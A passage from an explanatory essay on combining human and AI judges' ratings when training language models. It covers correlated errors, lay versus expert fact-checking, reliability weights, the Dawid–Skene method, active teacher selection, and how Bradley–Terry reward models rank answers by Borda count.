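| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of c, the effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/c, however many people are added. At a correlation of 0.1, going from a thousand judges to a million raises the effective number by only about 0.1, while finding a thousand people whose errors have a correlation of 0.01 raises it from about ten to 91. The majority of a thousand independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would almost never be wrong. If correlated errors make those thousand judges equivalent to only ten, their majority is right roughly three times in four, though the exact figure depends on how their mistakes are spread across the questions.

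It is easiest to measure c directly with AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and the 94% predicted if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected with independent errors. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

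*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, between the errors of another set of ten AI judges. At that correlation, the ten provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when they all agree. Model family, prompt style and training seed did not explain the shared errors, so a developer cannot count on removing them by using judges from different companies.

People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the task. This implies correlations between their errors of about 0.08 to 0.16, so 0.1 is a realistic value for this kind of work. But Kohli treated the annotators' majority answer as correct, so a mistake that most of them made did not count as an error. The correlation could be higher if measured against an outside standard.

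### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Judging news is a hard test for a crowd of laypeople, because political loyalties could easily lead many of them to make the same errors. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,128 Americans for *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Facebook supplied 207 articles that its software had flagged as worth checking. Each participant rated 20 of them after reading only the headline and first sentence, and half the participants also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in full.

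The professionals' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and all three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. The researchers then averaged the ratings of lay crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. With eight people who had seen the publisher's name, the crowd's correlation with the professionals' average was 0.58, which is not significantly different from 0.62. With 22 such people it was 0.66, which is significantly higher. Crowds that had not seen the publisher's name needed 12 people to reach 0.57.

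A crowd of 26 people who knew the publishers rated an article that most of the professionals had called true above one that they had not 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the professionals were unanimous, and between 74% and 78% for the rest. Individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. Leaving out the less politically knowledgeable half of the participants did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, because averaging had already removed most of their errors. However, crowds drawn only from the more knowledgeable half needed about half as many people to match the professionals.

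The comparison slightly favors the crowd. Allen and colleagues compared each fact-checker with one other fact-checker, but compared the crowd with the average of three, which is a steadier target. They also could not audit how Facebook had chosen the articles.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. They asked ordinary people to judge popular stories soon after publication, and their published analysis excluded mainstream news sites. According to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact-Check Fake News in Real Time*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, both the crowds and machine-learning models built on their answers performed poorly compared with professionals at identifying false and misleading stories.

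Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, took articles from both studies and had 54 lay people rate each one under each of three sets of instructions. One group only read the article, another also searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found, and a third reviewed links from the searchers. Four journalists rated the same articles. The researchers scored panels of lay raters and panels of journalists by how well they predicted the ratings of one journalist left out of the panels. Panels of 16 or more raters who had searched for evidence predicted that journalist's ratings better than the three other journalists did. Searching for evidence and reviewing other people's links both reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives.

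This is good evidence that a lay crowd can match professionals if its members do some work first. It doesn't settle whether crowds can judge breaking news, because participants gave their ratings in March 2020, more than three weeks after the latest of Godel and colleagues' articles, by which time other reporting may have been available. The raters were also a selected group. Of 2,185 people assigned to search for evidence, 622 passed the qualification stage, which included a test of political knowledge. A minority of them did most of the rating. In that group, the median participant rated 14 articles, the mean was 40, and at least one person rated 368.

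Later experiments, reported in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), give more reason for caution about individual raters. American workers used a search engine to check statements by American and Australian politicians. The workers agreed little with one another, whether the rating scale had three, six or 100 levels, and their backgrounds affected how objectively they judged.

Allen and colleagues invited people to rate articles chosen at random. They point out that this makes it hard for a coordinated group to take over the vote. In chat systems, by contrast, users choose what to rate with a thumbs button, and nobody balances their politics or checks that they have looked anything up.

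### Seeing other people's answers

Judgments can also stop being independent when people know what others have said. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual answers. The researchers paid them for accuracy but not for agreeing.

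For numerical estimates, a simple identity connects the accuracy of a group with the variety of its answers:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

If the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130, their squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. Their average guess is 105, which has a squared error of 25. The difference between 650 and 25 is 625, the variance of the guesses. If the individual squared errors average the same, averaging the guesses helps more when they differ more.

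The choice of average also matters. The true number of murders was 198, but the ordinary mean of the first guesses was 838 because a few students guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so reduces the effect of very large ones, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean to measure the groups' accuracy.

When students saw others' answers, the variance of their estimates fell sharply, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, while the students grew more confident.

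"Undermine" is a strong word for this result, because the group's average did not get worse. Lorenz and colleagues note that its error declined slightly, especially when students saw the average. By the identity above, if the variance falls and the group's error doesn't rise, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, another experiment with groups of 12, likewise found that sharing estimates improved individual accuracy more than collective accuracy. But agreement becomes weaker evidence for an observer, since 12 people who have copied one another no longer provide 12 independent estimates.

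Later work disputes that social influence is generally harmful. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model that reproduced earlier experimental results to argue that the net effect depends on how diverse and how accurate the crowd is at the start. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reported that influence reliably improves a group's estimates in decentralized networks, where everyone has an equal voice.

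Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) tested a version of that idea in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, using data from four experiments with 2,885 people. When a few first guesses were far higher than the rest, giving some members more influence than others tended to improve the group's estimate, because extreme guesses can distort a plain average. When the guesses were spread evenly around a centre, equal influence worked better. Most of the tasks produced a few very high guesses. These findings concern numerical estimates, whereas thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings have no extreme values whose effect unequal influence could reduce.

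A developer who wants independent judgments should therefore collect each person's rating before showing them anyone else's. Thumbs buttons in a private chat already do this. But users can still make the same error, because many of them may find the same mistake in the AI's answer convincing.

### Rare subjects and missing judges

Both the theorem and the experiments are about groups in which everyone votes on a question that many people know something about. Lorenz and colleagues avoided questions that the students would have known nothing about. Facebook's articles were mostly about civic life and health, and some had been widely shared. An AI system also answers questions about regional building codes, minor languages and uncommon diseases, and most of its users can't judge those answers.

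Suppose an assistant has ten million users and gives the wrong dose for a drug that treats a rare disease. Each month 300 people ask about the drug, once each, and three of them are specialists who would recognise the error. If users rate 0.6% of answers, as the programmers who used Cider Chat did, the developer can expect about two ratings of the wrong answer a month, and one from a specialist about every four and a half years. Adding ten million users who never ask about the drug would not change either rate.

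Most of the ratings received come from people who cannot check the dose and can judge only whether the answer was clear, polite or reassuring. If the wrong answer reads better than the right one, these raters are like Condorcet's judges who are each right only 40% of the time, and collecting more of their votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Even if all three specialists responded, they would be an unreliable source of correction. When three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. But people in a small field often trained together or rely on the same textbook. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, three experts are worth only one and a half independent ones, and if they all follow the same outdated guideline, they are worth only one. One expert's mistake would also be a large share of the developer's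 evidence.

The model also changes on subjects that nobody corrects, because the reward model scores answers there too. If raters preferred confident answers on other subjects, preference tuning can make the model more confident about the drug as well, even though no rater judged whether the dose is right.

The total number of users is a poor indicator of how safe a system is on a particular subject. A more useful figure is the number of people who saw the answers on that subject, could judge them, responded, and did not all rely on the same source. For some subjects that number will be zero. A developer who has a few such people can use reliability weights to give their corrections more influence, but must first identify them.

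## Weighing expert corrections against lay ones

If a pharmacist marks an AI's answer about a drug as wrong and several ordinary users mark it as right, the developer has to decide how many users it takes to outweigh the pharmacist. For a yes-or-no question there is an exact answer, provided that the developer knows how accurate each person is and that their errors are independent. Nitzan and Paroush derived it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Each vote gets a reliability weight of

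w = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the person is right, and the side with the larger total wins. The rule also assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, regard only the independence assumption as truly restrictive, because a developer can easily measure how often each answer is correct and adjust for it.

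The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the person is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The last column of the table compares each person with a layperson who is right 60% of the time.

| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight | Equivalent number of laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
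| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

If seven laypeople all contradict an expert who is right 95% of the time, their combined weight is 2.84, slightly less than the expert's, and the expert has a 53% chance of being right. Eight laypeople have a combined weight of 3.24, which is more than the expert's, and they have a 57% chance of being right. If some laypeople side with the expert, only the margin between the two lay groups counts, so 50 votes against the expert and 42 in favour have the same effect as eight against. Anyone who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, which means their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

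Eight laypeople are a poor substitute for an expert, because they rarely all agree. A majority vote of laypeople needs about 65 voters for its outcome to be right 95% of the time. The margin needed to overrule the expert also depends heavily on how often each layperson is right. If each is right only 51% of the time, the margin must be 74 votes.

The developer has to estimate p, most simply by giving people test questions with known answers. A newcomer who gets three out of three right would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cautious rule for people with short records, in which the weight is the estimated accuracy minus one half. But this rule gives a very good expert too little weight, since five laypeople at 60% would outweigh an expert at 95%. Berend and Kontorovich also give a Bayesian rule, which combines each person's record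 with a prior assumption about how accurate people are. A common prior has the same effect as adding one right answer and one wrong answer to every record. The newcomer's odds of being right become 4 to 1, for a weight of 1.39, while an expert with 95 right answers out of 100 has odds of 16 to 1 and a weight of 2.77.

### When laypeople repeat the same belief

Correlated errors can make the laypeople's combined weight far too large. In the extreme case, eight laypeople all repeat the same website, which is right 60% of the time. Together, their eight votes provide only as much evidence as one, and the expert they contradict has a 93% chance of being right.

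A much weaker correlation has nearly the same effect when the laypeople are unanimous. Suppose one question in ten touches on a popular belief that every layperson repeats, and these beliefs are right 60% of the time. On the other questions, the laypeople judge independently with the same accuracy. The correlation between their errors is then 0.1, a realistic value for human annotators. If eight of them unanimously contradict the expert, the expert has a 91% chance of being right, because their agreement is much more likely to come from a popular belief than from eight separate judgments.

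A divided crowd of a hundred laypeople is better evidence against an expert than a unanimous one. If all hundred contradict the expert, they are almost certainly repeating a popular belief, and the expert has a 93% chance of being right. If they split 60 to 40 against the expert, they must have judged independently, so the majority has a 99% chance of being right. In real crowds, some people will resist a popular belief, but a vote much more lopsided than people's usual accuracy would produce should still make a developer suspicious.

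Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that the weights can fail even when the developer knows exactly how often each judge votes yes for each true answer. In their constructed example, two of three AI judges usually vote the same way and the third tends to differ. For one combination of votes, a calculation that assumes independence gives a 97% probability that the answer is yes. The correct calculation gives a 96% probability that it is no, because that combination is 25 times as likely when the answer is no. They instead estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, which did better than the standard methods on three real sets of judgments. But these estimates may be hard to make for a mass product, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number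 of judges, and two users may never have rated the same answer.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers often have no test questions for a subject. The standard way to estimate accuracy without them comes from medicine, where clinicians may record different things about the same patient and nobody knows for certain who is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the records alone.

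The simplest version gives each person a single accuracy rate. For example, five people, A to E, might each check seven AI answers and say whether each one contains an error.

| AI answer | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
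| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

1. Start by treating the majority's verdicts as correct.
2. Score each person against them. A and B agree with the majority on six of the seven answers, so their estimated accuracy is 86%. C, D and E agree on five, which gives 71%.
3. Use these accuracies as log-odds weights to work out how likely each verdict is. On answer 7, the two votes for "no" have a total weight of 3.58 and the three votes for "yes" have 2.75, so "no" now has a 70% chance of being correct.
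4. Score each person again, giving partial credit. Voting "no" on answer 7 now earns 0.7 of a point, and voting "yes" earns 0.3. The accuracy of A and B rises to 95%, and that of the others falls to 61%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

After one more round, the chance that "no" is correct on answer 7 is 99%. The estimates settle at 100% for A and B and 57% for C, D and E. A and B outweigh the other three on answer 7 because only A and B were consistent on the other answers.

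(Step 3 is the E-step, for expectation, and step 4 is the M-step, for maximisation, which give the EM algorithm its name. The full method also estimates how common each answer is.)

An estimated accuracy of 100% is hard to believe after only seven answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for this kind of analysis, notes that the EM algorithm often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's paper. By default, the package uses Bayesian estimates to avoid this.

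The general version estimates separate error rates for each true answer, which matters because experts may be cautious in one direction, and a single accuracy figure would hide that. Suppose a doctor catches 99% of the AI's errors but also objects to 40% of its correct answers. Her report of an error gets a weight of only 0.91, while her approval gets 4.09, because she would almost certainly have noticed an error.

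### When the majority shares a mistake

The Dawid–Skene method gives more weight to people who agree with others, so it can give experts less weight than non-experts. Suppose A and B are specialists and C, D and E are not. All five agree on the answers to four questions. On three other questions, C, D and E share a misconception and outvote A and B, who are correct.

The majority is now wrong on those three answers. In step 2, the laypeople score 100% and the specialists score four out of seven, or 57%. Step 3 gives the laypeople overwhelming weight and confirms the majority's verdicts, so the estimates never change. Thousands more answers with the same pattern would leave the specialists at 57%. A solution in which the specialists are right about everything is also stable, but the method assigns it a lower probability because, if errors are independent, three people are less likely than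 two to make the same mistakes by chance.

The votes alone cannot settle such a case. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) notes that the model usually needs an extra assumption, such as that people are right at least half the time on average. Without it, the votes would fit equally well if every correct answer were reversed and everyone's right and wrong answers were swapped. The assumption doesn't remove the misconception in the example, because the laypeople are right on four answers out of seven, which is more than half.

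Careless raters are much less of a problem than misinformed ones. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the Dawid–Skene method can find the right answers when most of a crowd are spammers, where majority voting can fail. People who click at random don't agree with one another consistently, so the careful minority stands out. According to the same paper, the method is more sensitive than majority voting to wrong assumptions about how people make errors.

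A developer can avoid underrating the specialists by setting their accuracy from outside evidence, such as test questions, instead of estimating it from agreement. In the example, if their accuracy is fixed at 95%, the more probable explanation of the votes is that the specialists are right. The test questions must cover the subject of the misconception, because laypeople who do well on easy questions will otherwise get too much weight on hard ones.

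### Expertise that depends on the question

A cardiologist's verdict on an answer about heart drugs deserves more weight than her verdict on one about tax law. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied this difficulty for systems that learn from comparisons. Such systems often use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra number β, which researchers call rationality:

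P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

A β of 1 gives the original formula. A person with a β of 0 chooses at random, and a person with a higher β picks the better answer more reliably. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β vary with both the person and the question, so that each teacher (their word for a correction source) has an area of expertise.

They tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk, with feedback from four simulated teachers who each specialised in different situations. With a teacher chosen at random for each comparison, the learning system averaged 396 on the balancing task and 259 on the walking task. Always choosing the teacher with the highest β for that comparison raised the averages to 756 and 890. The balancing scores varied widely between the five runs, but the gain on the walking task was large and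 consistent.

Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise because the two clips came from different specialists' areas. Similarly, a chat system might ask for a choice between an answer with sounder pharmacology and one with sounder insurance advice, which neither a pharmacist nor an insurance lawyer could judge well alone. Choosing pairs of similar clips reduced the problem but lowered the score on the balancing task to 580, possibly because the system learns little from similar clips. A combined strategy, which also favoured clips on which the system's estimates differed, scored 794.

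The experiment shows how much a system can gain by sending questions to the right specialist, but the researchers supplied the values of β. A real developer would have to learn them separately for every person and subject, which is unlikely to work because most users rate so few answers. It is more practical to estimate accuracy for groups, such as qualified pharmacists on questions about drugs, and adjust the estimate for individuals with long records.

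### Choosing whom to ask, and when

Expert time is expensive, so a developer also has to decide which questions to send to experts. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) treat this as a planning problem. At each step, the system either acts on its current estimates or pays to ask a teacher to compare two items. It simulates possible futures and asks only when the answer is likely to improve later decisions by more than the question costs.

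In one test, a program recommended AI conferences to a student without knowing which kinds of paper the student would find relevant. It could ask any of three professors, one of whom answered at random, one almost at random and one nearly perfectly. Over 1,000 steps, a method called Active Teacher Selection earned more reward than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also learned the values of the papers much more accurately when it could choose the professor than when it was assigned one at random. Random assignment is closer to how RLHF normally works.

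Another experiment used COVID-19 tests as the teachers: a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a more accurate RT-PCR test costing $62. The system had to protect patients while finding out which of two vaccines worked better. Giving out vaccines at random without testing anyone produced slightly better results during the trial because it saved money, but it never identified the better vaccine. Active Teacher Selection identified it with few tests. A developer who relies entirely on cheap lay ratings faces a similar trade-off, because the savings are immediate and the harm from what those ratings miss appears later.

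These were small problems in which the program could track every possibility. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that applying the method to a language model would take significant engineering. They also assume that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it.

*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system for cases in which asking more people is useless. Suppose a rater prefers the longer of two answers although the shorter one is better. If the developer asks for a second opinion from a judge who also favours length, the judge will probably confirm the mistake. A system that assumes the judgments are independent becomes more confident with each confirmation, and Yang and colleagues prove that it can become arbitrarily confident in the wrong answer. Their system estimates the chance that the judges share a bias together with the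 chance that the label is right. It can then stop asking for reviews and request a fresh judgment or refer the question to a final arbiter.

In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, estimating bias and correctness together reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65%, compared with estimating them separately. Planning several steps ahead instead of one reduced it by an average of 10.05%. These gains are modest, but the systems used for comparison already allowed for bias. Developers should therefore use expert corrections on questions where lay raters are likely to share an error, even if the lay raters all agree.

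### What a noisy teacher's mistakes reveal

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a system can learn more from a less reliable person than from the most reliable one available. When the less reliable person compares two options, how often they make mistakes shows how much the options differ in value.

In one pair of answers, the better answer scores 0.2 points higher, and in a second pair it scores 2 points higher. A nearly perfect teacher with a β of 50 picks the better answer more than 99.9% of the time in both pairs, so the two gaps look the same. A teacher with a β of 1 picks it 55% of the time in the first pair and 88% of the time in the second, so after enough comparisons the system can learn that the first gap is small and the second is large.

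The size of a gap matters whenever a decision involves a trade-off. In the conference example, papers on applications are worth 8 points to the student, papers on benchmarks 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, and averages 6.6. Another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, and averages 5.6. If applications were worth only 6 points, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better to recommend. A perfect professor would rank the three kinds of paper in the same order in both cases.

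Barnett and colleagues tested this with simulated restaurant recommendations and 21 teachers whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Choosing the most informative teacher for each question produced more accurate estimates than always asking the most reliable one. Reliable teachers were most useful at the start, when the system did not yet know which features of a restaurant people liked. Noisier teachers became more useful later, when the system needed to learn how much people liked those features.

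This is a weak argument for relying on lay ratings of difficult answers. The benefit depends on people making fewer mistakes as the gap in quality between two answers widens. But laypeople with a misconception may be most consistently wrong when the gap is large, as when a reassuring answer recommends a dangerous dose. The system must also know each teacher's β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the gap. A careful person comparing two similar answers can therefore produce the same votes as a careless person comparing two very different ones.

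Freedman and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem. If several teachers repeatedly compare the same pair, and the developer knows which item is better, each teacher's log-odds of choosing correctly are proportional to that teacher's β. In a simulation with two teachers, whose true β values were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to distinguish an expert from someone guessing, but not to choose between two fairly good teachers. It may be simpler to ask a reliable expert how much better one answer is, which provides the missing information directly.

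### What experts and users each know about an AI's answer

The 95% expert in the opening example is probably more accurate than a typical expert. Freedman and colleagues point out that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three influential RLHF studies published between 2020 and 2022, including InstructGPT. If two equally good judges make independent errors on questions with a single right answer, a 23% disagreement rate implies that each is right about 87% of the time, and a 37% rate implies about 75%. By the log-odds rule, such a judge should count as much as about three to five laypeople who are each right 60% of the time. The professional fact-checkers in Allen and colleagues' study also often disagreed with one another.

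Disagreement is an imperfect guide to accuracy, though. Experts can agree on a mistake, or disagree only because they value different things, such as brevity and completeness. The RLHF figures also come from older models. As models improve, they make fewer obvious mistakes, and a larger share of the remaining ones will probably take specialist knowledge to notice. If so, the gap between expert and lay accuracy on technical questions should widen even if everyone's judgment stays the same.

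Developers learn more from experts when they ask for reasons as well as a verdict. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well models answer health questions, scores each answer using criteria written by physicians. Written criteria let other physicians see what a colleague considered essential and dispute individual points. But they still measure answers against physicians' standards, and a patient may find a high-scoring answer impossible to follow.

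Laypeople are better judges than experts of what they meant to ask, whether they understood the answer and whether it worked when they tried it. They also know facts about their own situation, such as that they cannot swallow tablets or that the only pharmacy nearby closes at noon. A specialist who reads the conversation later has to guess at all of this. The complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded because they applied to only one person are often of this kind. They are good evidence of what that person needs, but they shouldn't change everyone else's answers.

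It therefore makes sense to ask the two groups different questions. A pharmacist can judge whether the dose is right, and patients can judge whether the instructions are clear. If the developer asks both groups for a single overall rating, a clear answer with the wrong dose may win because many more patients than pharmacists respond. Separate scores prevent this, and the developer can require an answer to pass the pharmacist's check before its clarity counts.

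### Checking credentials in a mass product

These weights help less if anyone can claim to be an expert. Suppose that real pharmacists are right 95% of the time, other users are right 60% of the time, and half the users who claim to be pharmacists are not. A claimed pharmacist is then right 77.5% of the time on average and should get a weight of 1.24, about as much as three laypeople. If a check reduces the share of false claims to 5%, the weight rises to 2.63, or about six and a half laypeople. A moderately good check recovers most of the value of expertise, as long as the people making false claims are uninformed rather than malicious. Attackers would target the same few answers, and on a rare subject a handful of them could outnumber the real specialists.

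Medical regulators in many countries publish registers of licensed practitioners, which makes the credentials of doctors and pharmacists relatively easy to check. But anyone can copy a name or licence number from a register, so the developer also needs proof that the account belongs to the listed practitioner. Each extra step costs money, requires users to give up some privacy and discourages busy professionals from taking part. Many kinds of expertise have no register. A retired machinist, a native speaker of a minor language or someone who has lived with a rare disease for 30 years may know more about the subject than anyone with a certificate.

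A record of past judgments can make up for some of these gaps, as it does for contributors to X's Community Notes. The developer can use the credential as a starting assumption and let the record gradually replace it. For example, a verified pharmacist might start with the equivalent of 19 right answers and one wrong one. If she then gets five of ten test questions right, her estimated accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and her weight from 2.94 to 1.39. An unverified user might start with the equivalent of six right answers and four wrong ones. After 40 correct answers in a row, that user's estimated accuracy rises to 92% and their weight to 2.44, which is higher than the pharmacist's.

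This works only if the test questions are fair. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of reliability may follow seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system using them may consult some groups too rarely. The error can be hard to discover because the system collects few further judgments from the people it has underrated. A developer can guard against this by still sending a small random share of questions to people with low weights and checking whether they do better than expected.

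## Combining people who disagree about what is good

Reliability weights make sense only when a question has a right answer. If a pharmacist and a patient disagree about a dose, at least one of them is wrong, and a developer can estimate which one is more likely to be wrong. But neither person has to be wrong when two people disagree about whether an assistant should joke with someone who has just lost a job. The Dawid–Skene method would still give each of them an accuracy score. If 60% of raters consistently liked the jokes and 40% consistently disliked them, the method would treat the 40% as usually mistaken and count their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

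Many disagreements mix facts with values. Two raters may disagree about a blunt answer on chest pain because one of them thinks bluntness frightens patients away from doctors, which a study could test. They may also disagree because one cares more about kindness and the other about speed, which no study would settle. A thumbs-down looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to ask raters for their reasons to tell the two apart.

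### Why reward models rank answers by Borda count

When a developer trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons, the model normally gets no record of who made which choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects people's judgments but does not reach the reward model "hidden context". They proved that a reward model fitted to such data with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

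The result follows because training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually got. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score, whichever answers it beat. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, has the same problem.

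Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A wins a majority vote against both B and C, but B has the higher average because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. From these scores, the formula predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A.

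Removing C reverses the order of A and B, since A then averages 0.6 and B averages 0.4. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed, and C was nobody's first choice. Voting theorists say that such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, gives this fault as a reason not to fit a single reward to people from many cultures. The fault matters in practice because people are often comparing whatever answers a model happened to generate. The order also depends on how often each pair is compared, and A would come first if people compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either of them with C.

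B is not obviously the wrong choice. Forty percent of people rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Borda count favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which is a reasonable aim for a product that everybody shares. (Bridging, the method behind X's Community Notes, pursues broad approval more directly, by scoring an item on the approval it gets from people who usually disagree.)

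Whether B is better depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't record. If the majority values A at 10 and B at 9, while the minority values B at 10 and A at 0, B averages 9.4 and A only 6. If the majority instead values B at 1 and the minority values A at 8, A averages 9.2 and B 4.6. C can keep its place in both groups' rankings, so the comparisons would be identical in the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such data, however much of it there is. They also found that Borda count normally gives the same order as the average if people's opinions scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. The two orders can differ when some answers divide people much more than others.

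Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information inconveniences 80% of students by 1 point each and benefits the other 20% by 50 points each. Including it raises the average benefit by 9.2 points, but 80% of students prefer answers without it, so preference tuning makes the assistant mention the grants less.

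People who understand Borda count can also exploit it. In the example with three answers, supporters of A could pretend to prefer C to B. If slightly more than a third of them did so, B's average would fall below 0.6 and A would win. This is hard to identify as feedback poisoning because these people do want A and misstate only their opinion of its closest rival.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, in which RLHF does respect majority votes if only one person judges each comparison. The reward model then has no split votes to average. But the developer also has no record of the disagreement, so the result helps little if the population is divided.

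### Who the raters are

Which answer wins can depend on who the raters are. In the example, B comes first as long as fewer than two-thirds of the raters support A. If A's supporters are 60% of the users but 75% of the raters, the reward model puts A first. A developer can correct for this, much as pollsters do, by giving each of A's supporters a weight of 0.8 and everyone else a weight of 1.6. These weights reflect how many users each rater represents, not how accurate the rater is. To calculate them, the developer must know which group each rater belongs to and each group's share of the users.

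Hired contractors, visitors to Chatbot Arena and the few people who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons all differ from the typical user. OpenAI sought a broad range of people for a public consultation in 2025 and recruited from 19 countries, but about a third of the participants lived in the United States and all had to read English.

### Distortion: how much a pooled model can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far a method that sees only comparisons can fall short of the best average result. They suppose that each user values each answer at some number between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst case, over all possible populations, of the ratio

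best achievable average value / average value that the method achieves

A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the value they could have had.

They also assume that each user chooses between answers by a personal Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality of β, the number that measures how reliably people pick what they value more. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

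(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With a β of 4.6, a user would pick an answer worth 0 over an answer worth 1 about 1% of the time. The limit is then about 2.34, so no method can guarantee users more than about 43% of the best average. The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others very slightly. If the groups have the right sizes, every comparison splits evenly, and a developer cannot tell which answer the minority wants so much.

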